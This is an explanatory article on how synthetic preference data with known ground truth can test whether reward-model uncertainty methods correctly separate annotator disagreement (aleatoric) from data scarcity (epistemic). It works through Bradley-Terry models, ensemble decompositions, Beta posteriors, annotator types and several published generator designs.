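# Synthetic preference data with known answers as a test of methods that separate disagreement from ignorance

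## Two kinds of uncertainty in preference data, and why neither can be read off

Synthetic preference data are simulated records of people choosing between two pieces of text. A program draws them from a probability model whose settings the programmer has fixed in advance. Researchers use such data mainly to test methods that learn from human comparisons and split their uncertainty into two parts, one from disagreement among people and one from a shortage of data. Researchers can check this split against synthetic data, but not against records of real choices, which don't contain the true size of either part.

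Most real preference data come from training language models. A developer shows an annotator a prompt with two candidate responses, and the annotator picks the better one. The prompt and its two responses make up a *preference pair*. The annotators represent a wider population, the *annotator pool*, whose judgments the developer wants to capture. Each pair has a *preference probability*, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator from the pool picks the first response. The developer uses many such picks to train a *reward model*, which gives a numerical score to any response to any prompt, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

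Scores and picks are different sorts of thing, and a rule has to connect them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for the two responses and $r$ for the score. Then

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, sets out the usual training recipe: adjust the scores so as to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one the annotator passed over. Only differences between scores enter this formula, so one can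 add a constant to every score without changing any prediction. (This looks like a technicality, but it causes trouble for ensembles, as will appear below.)

### Total uncertainty and its two parts

Suppose a reward model gives a pair of responses a preference probability of 0.5. The annotators may be evenly split, or the training data may contain nothing like this pair, and the model outputs 0.5 only for lack of evidence.

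*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone about to toss a fair coin cannot say whether it will land heads or tails, and studying the coin will not help. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. Uncertainty about the toss is *aleatoric*, which means that more data of the same kind will not reduce it. Uncertainty about the word is *epistemic*, which means that it comes from the learner's ignorance and more data can reduce it. In preference data, the aleatoric part consists of disagreement between annotators and inconsistency in each annotator's answers.

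A single probability cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine two people predicting a coin toss. One knows that the coin is fair, and the other considers every possible bias equally likely. Both average over the biases they consider possible and get 1/2, so the result doesn't show the difference in what they know.

The words "of the same kind" in the definition matter because the aleatoric uncertainty about a pair depends on how the data is collected. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when the learner has one feature and separate cleanly when it has two, so uncertainty that was aleatoric with one feature becomes resolvable with two. Similarly, if a preference dataset records only the votes, more votes will not remove the noise caused by a stable difference in taste between two groups of annotators. If it also records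 who voted, a model can learn each group's tastes, which account for part of the noise.

To recover the two parts one has to step back from the average and look at what went into it. Let $Y$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the reward model, and suppose that the learner holds a probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$ in the light of the data, the *posterior*. Each $\theta$ yields its own preference probability $p_\theta$ for the pair. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived the two decompositions that most later work uses. The first measures uncertainty by entropy:

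$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid \theta)\big] + I(Y;\theta).$$

The entropy of a choice between two options, measured in bits, is 1 when the probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The left-hand side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the entropy of the pick under a fixed $\theta$, averaged over $\theta$. This is the aleatoric part, the unpredictability that would remain if the true parameters were known. The remainder is the mutual information between the pick and the parameters. It is zero when every plausible $\theta$ gives the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge.

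Depeweg and colleagues give a reason for calling this remainder, the mutual information, epistemic. It equals the amount by which one more label on this input would, on average, reduce the entropy of the posterior over $\theta$. A label is therefore expected to be informative about $\theta$ when the value is large, but not when it is zero, however uncertain the pick itself may be.

The second decomposition uses variance and follows from the law of total variance. For a yes-or-no pick it comes to

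$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta),$$

with $\bar p$ the average of $p_\theta$. The total is the variance of a single pick under the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average variance of a pick once $\theta$ is fixed (aleatoric), and the second is the spread of the probabilities themselves (epistemic).

### How an ensemble estimates the terms

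Nobody can average over every parameter setting of a large neural network, so researchers commonly use an *ensemble*. They train several copies of the model from different random starting points and treat the copies as draws from the posterior. To reduce computation, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) trains only small networks on top of a frozen language model. It then computes the mutual information as the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

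The table works both decompositions through for three imaginary pairs and an ensemble of four, with entropies in bits.

| Preference probabilities from the four members | Total entropy | Aleatoric (entropy) | Epistemic (entropy) | Total variance | Aleatoric (variance) | Epistemic (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
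| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, and the total does not change. Only the differences between the members' predictions change, and the split depends entirely on them. This is a weakness of the method, because members can agree either because they learned the same thing from the data or because they share a starting point, an architecture or a blind spot. For example, if all the members of an ensemble begin with scores near zero, they may all still return 0.5 on a pair unlike anything in training. The result will then match the first row of the table, pure disagreement among annotators, even though the uncertainty actually comes from ignorance.

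The ensembles in *RewardUQ* include a penalty that ties each member to its own random starting point, so that the members do not all drift together. A second penalty centres the scores around zero. The ensemble method measures epistemic uncertainty by the standard deviation of the members' scores, and two members can agree on every comparison while their scores differ by a constant. Without centring, that constant would count as epistemic uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, the smaller reward models produced preference probabilities bunched around 0.5. The evaluation data came from the same annotators for every model, so the extra bunching cannot reflect extra disagreement among them. But if every member of an ensemble had this bunching, the ensemble would report it as aleatoric uncertainty.

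### Noise in the label, or noise in the reward

Reward models also differ in where they represent disagreement. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each response one fixed true score and treats only the annotator's choice as random, like the toss of a weighted coin. *RewardUQ* notes in an appendix that, under this assumption, all the aleatoric uncertainty comes from label noise and none from the reward itself. Any spread in the estimated scores is therefore epistemic under this model.

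Mean-and-variance reward models put the noise one step earlier, in the score itself. They treat a response's score as normally distributed and output its mean and variance. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* on the ground that preferences vary between people and, with mood and context, within one person. Their model predicts a mean and a variance for each of several attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, and they use the sum of the variances to measure aleatoric uncertainty. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they train three such models and take the largest gap between any two models' scores for the same response.

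For a single pair, the two accounts predict almost the same thing. *RewardUQ* shows that normal noise in the scores flattens the Bradley-Terry curve, and that as the noise grows, every comparison approaches 0.5. If two responses have fixed scores one point apart, the better one gets 73 per cent of picks. If the mean scores are instead two points apart and the difference between them has normal noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8, the figure is again about 73 per cent. Votes on that pair would look the same in either case, yet the reward has no aleatoric uncertainty in the first model and a great deal in the second. (Lou and colleagues train on numerical ratings of each attribute, which bear on the spread of scores more directly than comparisons do.) A claim that one method finds more aleatoric uncertainty than another therefore means little until one has checked which quantity each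 method measures.

### What hangs on the split

Some purposes don't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that a system that must answer immediately may not need to know why it is uncertain. Lou and colleagues are in a similar position. They note that the two sources are usually hard to distinguish, and because high uncertainty of either kind makes a score unreliable for training, they filter out or penalise such scores whatever the source.

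The split matters once someone can act on the uncertainty, most obviously by collecting more labels, because the epistemic term indicates where they would help. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on artificial regression problems in which the noise varied across inputs. In the first, the epistemic term was high where data were scarce, whereas total uncertainty did not identify those regions. When they used each quantity to choose new data points for 150 rounds, the epistemic term led to better predictions on that problem (a test log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better) and on a simulated dynamical system (1.18 against 0.57). On a third problem, where the two quantities rose and fell together, the results were about equal.

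The evidence from human preferences is less clear. According to Melo and colleagues, annotators in this field typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, so a learner that selects questions by total uncertainty may waste labels on questions that people will never agree about. Their method needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection on one dataset and 68 per cent fewer on another. But it combines the epistemic term with a second term that favours prompts unlike those already collected, which they added because selecting batches by the epistemic term alone kept producing near-duplicates. Other researchers had earlier tried the epistemic term alone and found no gain over random selection. The reduction in labels therefore does not show that the epistemic estimates were accurate.

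When the uncertainty comes from disagreement, collecting more labels is the wrong remedy, and smoothing the disagreement away may be worse. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that Bradley-Terry reward models fail to distinguish a unanimous judgment from the majority view of a divided group. Part of the cause is the labels. If a developer keeps only the majority choice for each pair, a pair on which all ten annotators agreed gets the same label as a pair on which only six of ten did, and the model learns to be decisive about both. *Diverging Preferences* proposes training on all the votes and modeling rewards as distributions.

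*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the distinction to decide whether to recruit more annotators for a pair or preserve the disagreement. It also argues that standard ensemble methods conflate the two cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, list three options: remove the disagreement as noise, personalise the system to different users, or ask again. A developer who mistakes a value conflict for a lack of data will pay for more votes that don't settle it, while the opposite mistake preserves a division that may not exist.

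### Why ordinary data cannot confirm a split

People observe votes, usually only one or a few for each pair, and never the underlying preference probability. A developer therefore can't compare a method's aleatoric estimate for a pair with the true probability to check whether the method has split its uncertainty correctly.

A few votes give a poor estimate of how a pool of annotators would split on a pair of responses. If 70 per cent of the pool would pick the first response, three annotators drawn at random will still be unanimous 37 per cent of the time, and the pair will then look uncontroversial. Estimating that share to within five percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, takes more than 300 votes on that pair.

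A model can pool evidence across pairs, which is how reward models learn from one vote per pair, but pooling does not make the check possible. In a small experiment in *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), a model trained on inputs with one answer each could not tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, as the paper's theory predicts. The same approach with two independent answers to each input gave a usable signal of ignorance. The idea goes back to *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to predict two independent responses to the same input and gives it the first when it predicts the second. If the model has the true distribution, the first response does not improve its prediction of the second. Any improvement measures how far the model's distribution is from the truth. Applying this to preferences would require at least two independent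 votes on the same pair, which a dataset with one vote per pair does not have.

A very large dataset can provide a reference estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, though not a known answer. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle calls methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete", approximates the true aleatoric part of a regression problem by training five networks on all 1,206,737 observations and averaging their noise estimates. It then compares this reference with estimates from models trained on one per cent of the data, to show how a shortage of data can distort the aleatoric estimate as well as the epistemic one. This is a sensible stopgap, but the reference is itself the output of a model, so it would include any error that more data does not fix, and the comparison would not reveal it.

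The epistemic part is harder to check because it depends on the model and its training data, not just on the pair. Two reward models trained on the same votes can have different epistemic uncertainty about the same pair, and one model's uncertainty can change after a new batch of labels, so no survey of annotators, however large, could measure it. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected extra loss of the particular predictor in use, averaged over all the truths that its training sample leaves open. (Other definitions compete with this one, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds rival definitions of the aleatoric part too.) Computing this average requires the *reference posterior*, the correct distribution over possible truths given the sample.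 That in turn requires the probabilities of the various truths before any data arrived and the exact process by which a truth produces noisy labels, and nobody has either for human preferences.

Most benchmarks therefore rely on indirect tests, such as checking whether the epistemic estimate rises on inputs unlike the training data. Wizgall and colleagues point out that a method can pass such a test with an incorrect estimate and fail it with a perfect one.

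Synthetic data supplies the missing quantities because its generator sets them in advance. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives a simple example. Its inputs are random numbers, and an explicit function $f^*$ sets the true probability of a "yes" label at each one. The program draws 10,000 labelled examples to train a model, 5,000 further inputs with 100 independent labels each, and 500,000 more for the final test. Since $f^*$ is a formula, anyone can compute the exact aleatoric uncertainty at any input, and the 100 labels cost nothing.

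A fixed function of this sort gives the true probabilities but not a distribution over the other functions that might have produced the same sample. To provide that distribution, the program must also draw the true function at random from a prior specified by its designer. Given the prior and the noise process, Bayes' rule yields a reference posterior for any sample, and one can compare a method's epistemic estimate with the correct value for that model and sample.

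## How a generator with known answers is built

A generator of synthetic preference data usually represents each response as a list of random numbers, called its *features*, rather than as text, and computes everything else from those numbers. In a real reward model, a language model turns a prompt and a response into a similar long list of numbers, and a final layer computes the score from it. The generator uses random numbers in place of the language model's output.

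### From features to votes

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use no prompts and give each response 20 features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Leaving out the prompt loses little, because any part of a score that depends only on the prompt cancels when the two scores are subtracted. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, go further and describe each pair by a single vector. Swapping the two responses flips the vector's sign, which changes the preference probability from $p$ to $1-p$.

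The next step is to define the true reward, which the learner will later try to recover. The simplest choice is a weighted sum of the features, $r^*(x) = w \cdot x$. The program draws the weights $w$ at random and keeps them fixed while it produces a dataset. With a single $w$, all annotators have the same preferences, and their labels differ only because of mistakes. To make their tastes differ, the programmer replaces the single $w$ with several *annotator types*, each with its own weights and share of the pool.

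A rule then turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve. Zhao and Jun mention two alternatives, the cumulative normal curve and a straight line that reaches 0 at a gap of −1 and 1 at a gap of +1. For a gap of one point the logistic curve gives a preference probability of 0.73, the normal curve 0.84 and the line 1. The variance of a single vote is then about 0.20, 0.13 or zero, so the true aleatoric uncertainty depends on the rule as well as on the reward. Much of the difference between the two curves is only a matter of scale: multiply the gap by 1.7 before applying the logistic curve, and it stays within about one percentage point of the normal curve everywhere. The size of the gaps relative to the noise matters far more. (Some generators put the noise in the scores instead, to suit the mean-and-variance reward models described above.)

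To draw a vote, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and records a vote for the first response if the number is below the preference probability. If the generator includes annotator types, the program first picks an annotator, and the programmer has to decide whether the dataset will record which annotator voted.

The remaining settings, which control ignorance, are the number of pairs, the number of votes on each pair, and the region of feature space from which the pairs come. With 20 unknown weights, 50 votes leave much more uncertainty about their values than 5,000 do. A gap in coverage produces ignorance only about what is missing. If the two responses in every training pair have the same value for the seventh feature, the votes carry no information about the seventh weight, and a good method should report high epistemic uncertainty on test pairs that differ mainly in that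 feature.

Real datasets offer little choice here. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) needed several annotations per comparison to use the share of annotators on each side as a "soft" label. It used four public datasets, the largest with about 40,000 comparisons.

When the learner chooses its own questions, as in Zhao and Jun's work, the programmer no longer controls the coverage. The reference posterior remains valid because Bayes' rule needs only the questions asked and the answers received, but ordinary confidence intervals may become invalid. The bound that Zhao and Jun rely on holds only if no question was chosen based on earlier answers, so their main algorithm finishes by asking the annotators its whole list of questions a second time.

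What remains is to compute the truths. A single pair is enough to show how, starting with disagreement.

### Disagreement on one pair

Suppose that 60 per cent of the pool belongs to a type that picks response A with probability 0.9, and the other 40 per cent to a type that picks it with probability 0.2. The preference probability is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62,$$

and the variance of a vote from a randomly drawn annotator is $0.62 \times 0.38 = 0.2356$. The law of total variance, applied this time to annotator types instead of model parameters, splits the figure in two:

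$$0.2356 = \underbrace{0.6\,(0.9 \times 0.1) + 0.4\,(0.2 \times 0.8)}_{0.118} \;+\; \underbrace{0.6\,(0.28)^2 + 0.4\,(0.42)^2}_{0.1176}.$$

The numbers 0.28 and 0.42 are the distances of the two types' probabilities from the pool's 0.62. The 0.118 is *within-annotator variance*, which arises because the same person might answer a question differently if asked again. The 0.1176 is *between-annotator variance*, which comes from the stable difference in taste between the two types.

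A stable difference in taste is irreducible only for a model that cannot tell the groups apart. The correct aleatoric value is therefore 0.2356 for a model that receives only the prompt and the responses. For a model that also receives the annotator's type, it is 0.09 or 0.16, depending on the type, and 0.118 on average. If a benchmark gave the model the type but still used 0.2356 as the true value, a correct method's average estimate would appear to be wrong by a factor of two.

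In an intermediate case, the model is given each annotator's identity but not their type. Before any votes, an annotator has a 0.6 chance of belonging to the larger type. One vote for A raises that to $0.54/0.62$, or about 0.87, and raises the chance that the same person would pick A on the next vote from 0.62 to 0.81. Part of the between-annotator variance here is ignorance about one individual, and asking that person more questions reduces it.

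The same total variance of 0.2356 can be split differently within and between annotators. If everyone in a pool picks A with probability 0.62, all of the variance is within annotators. If 62 per cent of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, all of it is between annotators. A programmer can build all three pools and check whether a method distinguishes them.

### Ignorance on one pair

For the epistemic side, the program draws the preference probability $p$ of a pair from a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and then draws votes. The uniform prior is $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, where $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ is the distribution with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $k$ votes for A out of $n$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior $\text{Beta}(1+k,\,1+n-k)$, so nine votes for A out of 18 give $\text{Beta}(10,10)$.

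Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, so the entropy of the predicted vote is $\ln 2$ in each case, which is 0.693 nats, or one bit. (A nat is the unit of entropy used with natural logarithms.) Splitting this total requires the expected entropy, which is the average of $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ over the posterior.

Two facts about the Beta distribution are enough. Multiplying the density of $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ by $p$ gives $a/(a+b)$ times the density of $\text{Beta}(a+1,b)$. And the average of $\ln p$ under $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ is $\psi(a)-\psi(a+b)$, where the digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. (To see this, differentiate the logarithm of the distribution's normalising constant with respect to $a$.) Together they give

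$$\mathbb{E}[p\ln p] = \frac{a}{a+b}\big[\psi(a+1)-\psi(a+b+1)\big].$$

The same argument works for $1-p$, with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Adding the two expressions and changing the sign yields

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(a+b+1) - \frac{a}{a+b}\,\psi(a+1) - \frac{b}{a+b}\,\psi(b+1).$$

For whole numbers, a difference between digamma values is a sum of reciprocals. Beta(1,1) gives $\psi(3)-\psi(2) = 1/2$, and Beta(10,10) gives $\psi(21)-\psi(11) = 1/11 + 1/12 + \dots + 1/20$, which is 0.669. Subtracting each from 0.693 leaves an epistemic part of 0.193 nats with no votes and 0.024 nats with 18 votes. The table adds three more cases.

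| Votes for A | Posterior | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | Beta(1,1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 1 of 2 | Beta(2,2) | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.110 |
| 2 of 2 | Beta(3,1) | 0.562 | 0.458 | 0.104 |
| 9 of 18 | Beta(10,10) | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| 16 of 18 | Beta(17,3) | 0.423 | 0.399 | 0.024 |

The epistemic part depends almost entirely on the number of votes. How the votes divide mostly affects the aleatoric part, and that effect grows as votes accumulate. Anyone can check the figures by running the program many times and keeping only the pairs that received nine of 18 votes. The true probabilities of those pairs will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, as Beta(10,10) predicts.

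These are the correct values for a learner that has seen particular votes, and they differ from the values for the pair itself. If the program drew $p = 0.9$ for a pair, the entropy of a vote on that pair is 0.325 nats, but the correct aleatoric part for a learner that has seen no votes is 0.5 nats. Both values can be calculated from a formula, so anyone running a test has to choose which one to use.

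The Beta example is unusually convenient because its posterior is easy to compute. With a linear reward and many features, every vote affects the estimate for every pair, and the posterior generally has no formula that is easy to evaluate. The program has to approximate it by drawing a large sample of plausible weights, so the epistemic truth is only as accurate as the sampling, although the aleatoric truth remains exact.

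### What published designs let a researcher set

Frankel and colleagues wanted to combine a few human labels with many labels from a biased AI "teacher". In their generator, the teacher scores responses with the weights $w + \mu v$, where $v$ is a random unit vector and $\mu$ sets the size of the bias. The experiments raise $\mu$ from 0 to 1 in steps. The learner gets 50 pairs with human labels and 5,000 with the teacher's. The bias falls under neither kind of uncertainty, because more labels from the same teacher do not remove it and it involves no disagreement among annotators.

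For the human labels, the program adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the true gap and records the sign of the result. Frankel and colleagues say that this makes about 30 per cent of pairs ambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with the other settings. With 20 standard normal features and 20 standard normal weights, the gap between two responses has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the noise flips only about 2.5 per cent of labels. Calling 30 per cent of pairs ambiguous would mean including some whose label would flip less than once in a million draws. Two annotators simulated this way would agree on about 96 per cent of pairs, whereas Melo and colleagues put agreement among real annotators at 60 to 75 per cent. Matching that range would require noise with a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 9.5.

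As configured, this generator therefore has almost no aleatoric uncertainty to estimate, though that doesn't weaken the experiment as a test of learning from few labels. Frankel and colleagues divide the test pairs at the median gap into an easy half and a hard half, and find that their method gains most on the hard half. By the same arithmetic, noise would flip only about one human label in 20 even in the hard half, so those pairs are hard mainly because 50 labels leave the weights poorly known.

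Zhao and Jun's generator is near the opposite extreme. They study which pairs a learner should ask about, using a pool of 100 comparisons in 15 dimensions with fixed margins (absolute differences in true score). Sixty "easy" comparisons have margins between 0.61 and 1, and 40 "hard" ones have margins between about 0.045 and 0.09. Under the logistic rule, the better response gets 51 to 52 per cent of votes on a hard comparison and 65 to 73 per cent on an easy one, so even the easy ones would count as controversial in most datasets.

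The 60 easy vectors have length one and point in many different directions. The 40 hard vectors have length 0.15 and, apart from small components along the true weights, all lie along one shared line. The true weight vector has length one, so a hard comparison must have a preference probability between 0.46 and 0.54, whichever way the weights point. A learner given these lengths would start with very little epistemic uncertainty about how people will vote on a hard comparison, and nearly maximal aleatoric uncertainty. It would start with much more epistemic uncertainty about an easy comparison, whose probability could lie anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73.

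Uncertainty sampling, a standard selection rule, always selects the comparison with the smallest estimated margin for labeling. In this pool it selected the hard comparisons and collected too little data on the directions that only the easy ones cover. Zhao and Jun counted the comparisons whose estimated margin exceeded its estimated uncertainty. By this count, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method they tried, with both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. The result shows that a generator can separate the two kinds of uncertainty and expose a rule that conflates them. Zhao and Jun built the pool to cause this failure, so the result is not evidence of how often it occurs with real data.

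How hard a comparison is also depends on the question. The vote share on a hard comparison is easy to predict, because it is close to 50 per cent, but the majority response is difficult to identify. For the comparison with the narrowest margin, it would take around 7,600 votes on that comparison alone to distinguish the share from an even split at 95 per cent confidence, while an easy comparison needs at most 40.

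A simpler design uses a ranking and controls noise with one parameter, $\beta$. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, place $n$ items in a known order and give them equally spaced Bradley-Terry scores, so that an item beats one $d$ places below it with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$. Every comparison is a coin toss at $\beta = 0$, and the outcomes approach certainty as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 0.3$, an item beats its immediate neighbour below 57 per cent of the time and an item ten places below it 95 per cent of the time.

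One experiment fixed $n$ at 30 and $\beta$ at 0.3 and varied only the share of pairs given to the ranking method, from 20 per cent to 100 per cent. It measured a coefficient of consistency, which falls as the votes contain more circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and Kendall's $\tau$ between rankings from two separate samples, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The consistency estimate stayed at about 0.86 throughout, while $\tau$ rose from about 0.55 to 1. The noise in the comparisons had not changed, so the instability at low coverage came from missing data.

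The final value is 1 because both samples then contain every pair from the same set of simulated votes, so they must produce the same ranking, including any mistakes. The experiment therefore captures ignorance due to unseen pairs but not ignorance due to having only one noisy vote on each pair. In a separate experiment with complete data, Pokharel and colleagues drew fresh votes for each run and compared the rankings with the known order as well as with each other. At a consistency of 0.5, agreement between runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100, because each item then takes part in more comparisons.

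The choice of voting rule came under study some years earlier, in work on agents that act in a simulated world. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, considered annotators who compare two short stretches of behaviour. Most researchers assumed that people prefer the stretch with the larger *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected along the way. Knox and colleagues proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. If $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward obtainable from state $s$ onward, and chance plays no role, then a stretch from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ with partial return $R$ has regret

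$$V^*(s_0) - \big(R + V^*(s_T)\big).$$

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one stretch it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both stretches have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return rule predicts an even split. The stretch towards the goal has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$, while the stretch away from it has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. Under the regret rule, an annotator prefers the stretch towards the goal with probability $\sigma(4)$, or 0.98. The aleatoric variance is therefore 0.25 under the partial-return rule and 0.018 under the regret rule, although the true reward and the two stretches are the same.

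Knox and colleagues note that the two rules coincide when both stretches begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions if each added word is treated as a step. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters for ordinary preference pairs, but it does matter when annotators judge fragments.

In each of these four designs, all the votes come from a single true reward or a single true order. None of the designs has annotator types, so the between-annotator variance is zero and they can't show that a method detects differences in taste. Frankel and colleagues and Zhao and Jun draw the true weights from a stated distribution, so a reference posterior exists for both designs, although neither study needed to compute it. Pokharel and colleagues set the scores by formula, which gives known probabilities but no prior.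 A prior would have to be added to get a correct epistemic value from their design.

### Matched and mismatched generators

A *matched* generator satisfies the assumptions of the method under test, and a *mismatched* one breaks at least one of them. Knox and colleagues first ran matched tests, which checked whether each voting rule could recover a reward from votes that the same rule had produced, and then turned to votes from people. It makes sense to start with matched tests because a method that fails under these most favourable conditions needs no further testing. Success shows that the formula and the training procedure work when the assumptions hold, but not whether they work when the assumptions are broken.

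Annotator types provide a mismatch that is easy to work out by hand. If each type in the worked example's pool follows the Bradley-Terry rule with its own linear reward, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.2 to a gap of about −1.4. For a second pair whose features differ in the same direction but by twice as much, both gaps double. The larger type then picks the first response with probability 0.988 and the smaller with probability 0.059, so the pool picks it 61.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as for the first pair.

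A Bradley-Terry learner with one linear reward handles this badly. If it fits the first pair exactly, its gap there is 0.49, so it must predict a gap of 0.98 on the second pair, which is a preference probability of 0.73. On that pair, the expected value of $-\log$ of the probability given to each vote is then 0.695 nats, slightly worse than the 0.693 it would get by answering 0.5. More votes would lead the learner to a compromise between the two pairs that is wrong on both.

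An uncertainty decomposition has no natural place for this error. With plenty of data, every member of an ensemble of such learners would arrive at the same compromise, so the epistemic part would be small. The aleatoric part would be computed from the wrong probability. A matched generator cannot reveal this failure.

Some mismatches between generator and learner are accidental. Frankel and colleagues describe their votes as Bradley-Terry votes with annotator noise. But their rule adds normal noise and takes the sign, so the vote probabilities follow the cumulative normal curve, while their learner assumes the logistic one. This hardly affects accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher, but it does affect their second measure, the squared distance between the learned and true weights. With unlimited human labels from this generator, a logistic learner would converge to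 weights about 3.6 times too large, because only a steep logistic curve resembles a normal curve with so little noise. The distance would therefore not shrink to zero, even though the learner ranked every pair correctly.

Real data can also show that a generator differs from what it is meant to imitate. In the equally spaced design, the share of three-item groups that form a circle falls as items are added, roughly in proportion to $1/n^2$. Pokharel and colleagues compared this with the choices of three language models deciding which of two households should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients to see first. In the models' choices, the share stayed about constant as the lists grew.

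The mismatch that Pokharel and colleagues found does not refute the Bradley-Terry rule, because it may come from how the generator places its items rather than how it draws its votes. Equal spacing with a fixed $\beta$ widens the range of scores as the list gets longer, so most pairs end up far apart and nearly certain. New households, however, presumably fall within the same range of need as the old ones. If the range stays fixed and the items crowd together inside it, the Bradley-Terry rule predicts a roughly constant share of circles. An earlier generator from Negahban and colleagues, which Pokharel and colleagues cite, spaces its scores this way.

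### Moving the two uncertainties separately, and scoring the result

Testing whether a method separates disagreement from ignorance requires pairs that are high in one and low in the other. If the two rise and fall together, a method could report the same number for both and appear to measure each well. Simple generators tend to have this problem, because more annotator noise increases disagreement and also makes each vote less informative about the reward. Ignorance then increases too, unless the programmer adds votes to compensate.

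The usual remedy in experimental design is to cross the settings. For example, preference probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 could be combined with vote counts of 2, 20 and 200, with equally many pairs generated for each of the nine combinations. The coverage experiment of Pokharel and colleagues corresponds to one line of such a grid, with the noise held constant. In a reward model, the votes on one pair also affect the predictions for similar pairs, so the nine groups need separate regions of feature space. Otherwise, votes on the pairs with 200 will affect the predictions for nearby pairs with only two.

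Even in a crossed design, whether disagreement and ignorance are separated depends on how they are measured. In the table above, the epistemic part is 0.024 nats for both 9 votes out of 18 and 16 out of 18. Measured by variance, it is 0.0119 for the first and 0.0061 for the second, because the variance of a Beta distribution shrinks as its mean moves away from 0.5. When variances are used, the true epistemic part therefore depends on how evenly people divide, and this dependence is not a fault of the method.

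Frankel and colleagues report accuracy and mention two other measures, the distance between weights and the log-loss, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the observed votes. None of these tests a decomposition, since a model can predict votes well and still attribute its uncertainty to the wrong source. Known probabilities make the log-loss more useful. A model's expected log-loss can't be lower than the entropy of the vote, so subtracting that entropy gives the avoidable loss. On the doubled pair above, the entropy is 0.666 nats and the learner's avoidable loss is 0.029 nats.

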